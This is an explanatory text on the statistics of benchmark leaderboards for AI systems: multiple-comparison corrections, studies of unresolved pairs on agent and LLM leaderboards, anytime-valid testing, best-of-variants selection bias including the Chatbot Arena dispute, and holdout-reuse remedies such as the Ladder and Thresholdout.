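Leaderboards usually rank many systems at once, which makes a large gap more likely to arise by chance. Suppose ten systems all have a true accuracy of 75% and take the same 130-question test. Each score has a standard error of 3.8 points, and the highest and lowest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution are on average 3.08 standard deviations apart. If the ten scores were independent, first and last place would differ by an average of about 12 points, or 15 questions.

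Shared questions reduce the spread because an unusually hard set lowers all ten scores together. If the systems' question scores have a correlation of 0.5, half the variance of each score is common to all ten and doesn't affect the spread. The remaining variance has a standard deviation of 3.8 × √0.5, or 2.7 points, which gives an average spread of about 8 points, still more than twice the gap between A and B.

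Ten systems form 45 pairs. If all ten are equally good and an analyst tests every pair with a false-positive rate of exactly 5% per test, at least one of the 45 results will be significant about 63% of the time.

### Corrections for many comparisons

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of comparisons, so with m comparisons a p-value must be 0.05/m or less to count as significant. This keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5%, whether or not the comparisons are related, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities.

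Holm's method gives the same guarantee and never finds fewer differences. The analyst sorts the p-values, compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the false discovery rate, which is the average share of false positives among the significant results. The analyst ranks the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest one that is at most 0.05 × i/m, where i is its rank. That result and all those with smaller p-values count as significant.

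Suppose an analyst compares A with five other systems, B to F, using the exact McNemar test:

| Comparison | Split | Exact p-value | Bonferroni cutoff | Holm cutoff | Benjamini–Hochberg cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | 20–5 | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| A and D | 16–4 | 0.012 | 0.010 | 0.0125 | 0.020 |
| A and E | 9–1 | 0.021 | 0.010 | 0.017 | 0.030 |
| A and F | 15–5 | 0.041 | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
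| A and B | 15–10 | 0.42 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

Without a correction, A is significantly better than four of the five. The number falls to three with Benjamini–Hochberg, two with Holm and one with Bonferroni. Holm is the better choice when even one false claim would be a serious problem. Plain Bonferroni has little advantage over Holm except that it is easier to calculate. Benjamini–Hochberg suits someone sorting through a long leaderboard who can accept a few false claims.

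However, Srinivasan and Menzies point out that Benjamini–Hochberg does not guarantee its error rate under every kind of dependence, and leaderboard comparisons are dependent because they share systems and questions. A stricter version divides every cutoff by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, where m is the number of comparisons. For 45 comparisons, this sum is about 4.4.

Comparing ten systems with each other involves 45 pairs, so the Bonferroni cutoff is 0.05/45, or 0.0011. A system that wins every discordant question then needs 11 of them instead of six, so the smallest gap that can be significant rises from 4.6 points to 8.5. Each further doubling of the number of comparisons adds one question to this minimum. For systems that disagree on 25 questions, as A and B do, the required lead rises from 11 questions to 17 (13.1 points), and the minimum detectable difference rises from 10.8 points to 15.8.

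The number of comparisons to correct for depends on the claim. A developer who compares one new system with nine existing ones makes nine comparisons, and the smallest gap that can be significant is then nine questions. An analyst who looks at a table of ten systems and then tests only first place against last has in effect made all 45 possible comparisons, because that pair has the widest gap.

### What happens to real leaderboards

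Srinivasan and Menzies applied the exact McNemar test to records from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which publishes the results and costs of AI agents. They kept 262 runs on seven benchmarks, where a run is one execution of an agent with particular settings. Within each benchmark they compared every pair of runs, 5,371 pairs in total, and applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. They called a pair unresolved if its difference was not significant.

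| Benchmark | Tasks | Runs | Unresolved pairs, no correction | Benjamini–Hochberg | Bonferroni | Unresolved cost steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | 33 | 32 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 2 of 2 |
| CORE-Bench | 45 | 61 | 58.7% | 67.5% | 95.4% | 7 of 8 |
| SWE-bench (small version) | 48 | 34 | 36.9% | 40.1% | 62.6% | 3 of 4 |
| TAU-bench Airline | 50 | 47 | 68.1% | 79.8% | 96.4% | 6 of 6 |
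| SciCode | 65 | 38 | 97.7% | 100% | 100% | 2 of 2 |
| GAIA | 165 | 35 | 31.1% | 32.4% | 52.1% | 7 of 9 |
| USACO | 307 | 15 | 21.0% | 21.9% | 36.2% | 0 of 4 |

The last column is about value for money. For each benchmark, Srinivasan and Menzies listed the runs whose accuracy no cheaper run matched, then tested the difference in accuracy between each run and the next more expensive one on the list. Of the 35 differences, 27 were unresolved. On SWE-bench, the best run cost $170.78 and solved seven more of the 48 tasks than a run that cost $34.16, but this 14.6-point lead was not significant. The two runs may still differ in accuracy, as only 4.8% of the SWE-bench pairs had a 90% interval that lay within 10 points of zero.

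GAIA is the closest in size to a 130-question test, and about a third of its pairs were unresolved. Every pair on SciCode was unresolved, partly because of its size but mainly because its best and worst runs are only 9.2 points apart. In simulations based on the observed disagreements, a single uncorrected comparison reached 80% power at a true difference of 12.2 points on SciCode and 13.3 on GAIA. Without a correction, about 16 of SciCode's 703 pairs were significant, but tests at the 5% level could produce up to 35 on average even if all the runs were equally good.

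The Bonferroni column shows how much larger a gap must be to count as significant when every system is compared with every other. CORE-Bench has only 45 tasks, but its 61 runs form 1,830 pairs. To be significantly better than another run, a run would have to succeed on at least 17 tasks that the other failed, even if the reverse never happened.

Kotawala's 40 comparisons of open models come from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking that uses larger tests, with at least 1,172 questions each. Eleven of the 40 pairs were unresolved. These were all seven pairs with gaps of 2 points or less and four of the ten with gaps between 2 and 5 points. All 23 pairs with larger gaps were resolved. After a Bonferroni correction, 14 pairs were unresolved.

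Kotawala's study uses a stricter standard than the agent study for calling a gap resolved. The gap must be at least 2.80 standard errors, the requirement for 80% power, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.005. With the correction for 40 comparisons, it must be about 4.1 standard errors, for a p-value of about 0.00005. The ordinary Bonferroni cutoff for 40 comparisons is 0.00125, so some of the 14 unresolved pairs may be significant by that cutoff.

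A small test can still distinguish systems whose scores are far apart. On PolyRoute's 322 messages, 13 systems scored between 61% and 97%. Khan and K S found 55 of the 78 pairs significantly different at the 1% level, and 48 after a Bonferroni correction. Four systems still did not differ significantly from the leader.

### Leaderboards that keep changing

These corrections assume that the comparisons and the number of questions were fixed in advance, but public leaderboards keep adding comparisons and questions. Suppose an analyst adds 130 questions at a time, tests after each batch, and stops as soon as the result is significant. With up to five batches, two equally good systems would produce a significant result about 14% of the time. With no limit on batches, a significant result would eventually be certain.

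Kotawala therefore also uses an anytime-valid test, whose false-positive rate is at most 5% no matter when the analyst decides to stop. The test works like a series of bets. A gambler starts with 1 unit of money and stakes part of it on each discordant question. If the systems are equally good, every such question is a fair coin toss, so no betting strategy makes money on average. The chance that the gambler's money ever reaches 20 units is then at most 1 in 20, by Ville's inequality. The analyst can check after every question and declare a difference as soon as the money reaches 20 units.

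Kotawala's version averages many strategies, each of which assumes that A wins a different share of the discordant questions. If every share gets equal weight, the gambler's money after A has won w of m discordant questions is

2^m / ( (m + 1) · C(m, w) )

For A and B, with 15 wins out of 25, this is 0.39, so the gambler has lost money. If one system wins every discordant question, it needs eight wins to reach 20 instead of six. With 25 discordant questions, the required lead is 15 instead of 11.

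On longer tests, anytime-valid testing takes roughly twice as many questions as a single planned test. Kotawala calculates a ratio of 2.15 for MMLU-Pro, and in simulations anytime-valid testing needed 1.84 to 2.32 times as many questions on average before it stopped. It left five of the nine neighbouring pairs at the top of the MMLU-Pro ranking unresolved, compared with four under the ordinary test.

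Kotawala says the fifth pair is unresolved because its data don't cross the stricter threshold, but this seems wrong. One model won 1,680 discordant questions and the other won 1,454. The formula gives about 78 units for these counts, well above the threshold of 20. The pair is therefore significant even under continuous monitoring, and it counts as unresolved only because of the 80% power requirement.

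An anytime-valid test accounts for repeated looks at one pair of systems, but not for a growing number of pairs. An organiser who doesn't know how many comparisons to expect can test the j-th one at a level of 0.05/(j(j + 1)). These levels add up to no more than 0.05, however many comparisons there are. But by the 45th comparison, the smallest gap that can be significant is 17 questions, compared with 11 if the organiser had planned for 45 comparisons from the start.

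### Choosing the best variant

Many comparisons never appear on a leaderboard. A developer might try several prompts, or several checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training), on the same 130 questions and publish only the best score. That score is too high on average, because the winner is partly the variant that suited these particular questions. If k variants are equally good, the average excess is

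bias = s × √(1 − r) × e_k

where s is the standard error of one score, r is the correlation between the variants' question scores, and e_k is the average maximum of k draws from a standard normal curve. For 130 questions and a true accuracy of 75%, this gives:

| Variants tried | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.8 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 points | 1.0 points | 0.7 points |
| 5 | 3.1 points | 2.0 points | 1.4 points |
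| 10 | 4.1 points | 2.6 points | 1.8 points |
| 20 | 5.0 points | 3.2 points | 2.2 points |
| 50 | 6.0 points | 3.8 points | 2.7 points |

Variants that differ only slightly give nearly the same answers, so choosing among them adds less bias. The bias is also smaller if the variants differ in quality, since part of the winner's lead then reflects a real difference.

If A were the highest-scoring of eight variants, each exactly as good as B, it would lead B by an average of 3.8 points at a correlation of 0.5, which is the whole gap in the running example. An ordinary test would find A significantly better than B about one time in eight, instead of one time in 40. A single significant gap is exaggerated in a similar way, but picking the best of several variants exaggerates the gap even if nobody runs a test.

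The best-known dispute about this practice concerns Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard on which users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed two million of these contests, covering 243 models. They found that the organisers let a few large companies test many variants privately and withhold the scores they didn't like. Meta tested 27 private variants in one month before it released Llama 4. The researchers disclose that several of them work at Cohere, whose own models compete on the leaderboard.

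The organisers replied that they publish a score only for the model that a company releases. Willison, a blogger, found this disappointing because it doesn't address the incentive to submit dozens of models and keep the best. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* argues that the bias vanishes quickly as new votes arrive. If a company tested more than ten variants in parallel, the organisers also promise to mark the released model's score as provisional until it has received 2,000 votes after release.

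The two sides also disagree about the size of the bias. A simulation by Singh and colleagues showed a gain of about 100 rating points from testing 20 variants. The rebuttal *Feedback on Figure 7* reports negligible differences between up to 50 simulated submissions of the same model, and argues that the 100-point gain depends entirely on the variance Singh and colleagues assumed.

That objection has some merit. The best of 20 draws is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so a gain of 100 points implies a standard deviation of about 54. The winning score is inflated if that spread is noise from having too few votes, but most of the winner's lead is real if the spread reflects real differences between the variants.

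There is less to dispute on a 130-question test, because the standard error is known to be about 3.8 points. There are also no new votes to average out the luck in the winner's score, and rerunning the winner on the same questions doesn't remove it.

### Scores that guide the next attempt

The bias can be much larger if each score influences what the developer tries next. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a simple attack on a competition with two possible answers per question. The attacker submits many random answer sheets, keeps those that score above 50%, and combines them by majority vote. Each sheet kept matches the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages. On 130 questions, 100 random sheets would be enough to score about 69%, although the attacker knows none of the answers and would get 50% on new questions.

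Researchers acting in good faith can produce a similar effect. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 random variables unrelated to its label. They selected variables whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and combined 500 of them into a classifier. It scored over 63% on the held-out set, even though no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%.

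Their remedy, Thresholdout, puts a program between the analyst and the held-out set. The program compares a system's score on the training data with its held-out score. If the two are within a threshold, such as 4 points, it returns the training score, so the analyst learns almost nothing about the held-out questions. Otherwise it returns the held-out score with random noise added. After returning a fixed number of these noisy scores, it stops answering. In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout prevented the false result.

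The Ladder is a simpler method for leaderboards. It reveals a new score only if the submission beats the entrant's previous best by more than a certain margin, and otherwise it repeats the old score. In the version that needs no tuning, the margin is one standard error of the paired difference. If B were the previous best and A the new submission, A's lead of five questions would exactly equal the margin, so the leaderboard would still show B's 71.5%.

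The Ladder and Thresholdout both have proven error bounds that hold however the analyst uses the scores, but these bounds guarantee very little with only 130 questions. For ten submissions to a test of that size, the Ladder's bound guarantees with 95% confidence only that the displayed score is within about 60 percentage points of the best true accuracy so far. Getting within 10 points would take about 26,000 questions. Thresholdout, with ten queries and a budget of one, would need about a million questions to get that close.

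These are worst-case bounds, and Dwork and colleagues say that the settings their proof requires are not meant for direct use. Loose mathematics is only part of the difficulty, since even for ten systems fixed in advance, the standard bound that Blum and Hardt start from allows errors of 15 points on 130 questions. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of questions the Ladder needs grows with the number of accounts an entrant holds and with the inverse cube of the allowed error. Halving the error therefore takes about eight times as many questions, instead of the usual four.

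### Why reuse has often done little harm

Researchers tuned image classifiers against the same public test sets for about a decade, so many expected the scores to be badly inflated. To check, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) followed the original procedures to build new test sets of 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet, described in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* Accuracy was lower on the new sets, by 3 to 15 points for CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points for ImageNet.

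Reusing the old test images probably did not cause the drop in scores. If it had, later models should have lost the most, because they had more opportunity to adapt to those images, but they lost the least. On CIFAR-10, the best model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while one of the weakest fell from 85.6% to 73.1%. Each point gained on the old test corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new test for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 points for ImageNet. The order of the models hardly changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder, and they recovered the original ImageNet scores almost exactly by choosing easier images from the same pool.

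Reuse can be harmless, according to Blum and Hardt, when developers use a test only to check whether a new system clearly beats their previous best. Such developers act much as the Ladder does and learn little about individual questions. In a Kaggle competition with 1,785 valid submissions, replacing the ordinary leaderboard with the Ladder barely changed the ranking.

Small tests lack the same protection. At 75% accuracy, the standard error on 10,000 questions is 0.43 points. Picking the best of 50 equally good variants, whose scores have a correlation of 0.5, then inflates the score by about 0.7 points, compared with about 6 points on 130 questions. The image models also varied widely in accuracy, which makes their overall order easy to preserve, but among the closest competitors on ImageNet, the first model fell to third on the new images and the fourth rose to first.

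### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to plan one comparison. If a developer names systems A and B, the test version and the scoring rule before either system is given the questions, the result needs no correction for multiple testing. The report can still include other comparisons as exploratory results, either with a correction or without a claim of significance.

A developer who needs to try many variants should choose among them on one set of questions and measure the winner on another. The winner's score on the second set is unbiased, no matter how many variants were compared on the first. Kaggle does this by showing a public leaderboard during the competition and basing the final ranking on a private one that uses different examples. Blum and Hardt used the private examples to check the top ten public submissions in the competition they studied. On these 8,400 examples, after a Bonferroni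 correction, the leader differed significantly only from the submissions in eighth and ninth place.

Splitting an existing set of 130 questions in half is a poor substitute for writing new ones, because it leaves only 65 for the final comparison. That raises the minimum detectable difference for systems like A and B from 10.8 points to 15.2. New questions also stop being fresh once scores on them start to influence development.

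If new questions are too expensive, disclosure lets readers correct for multiple comparisons themselves. Khan and K S ask everyone who claims a difference on PolyRoute to state how many comparisons they made. Singh and colleagues recommend that leaderboards permanently publish every score, including those of private variants, and limit each company to a few variants at a time, such as three. If a developer reports that A was the best of 20 variants, a reader can apply a cutoff of 0.05/20 to its comparison with B, which raises the smallest lead that can be significant to ten questions. This works only if the developer chose all 20 variants before seeing any of their scores. If each score influenced the next variant, a cutoff of 0.05/20 corrects for too few comparisons, and only a test on new questions can show how much of A's lead is real.
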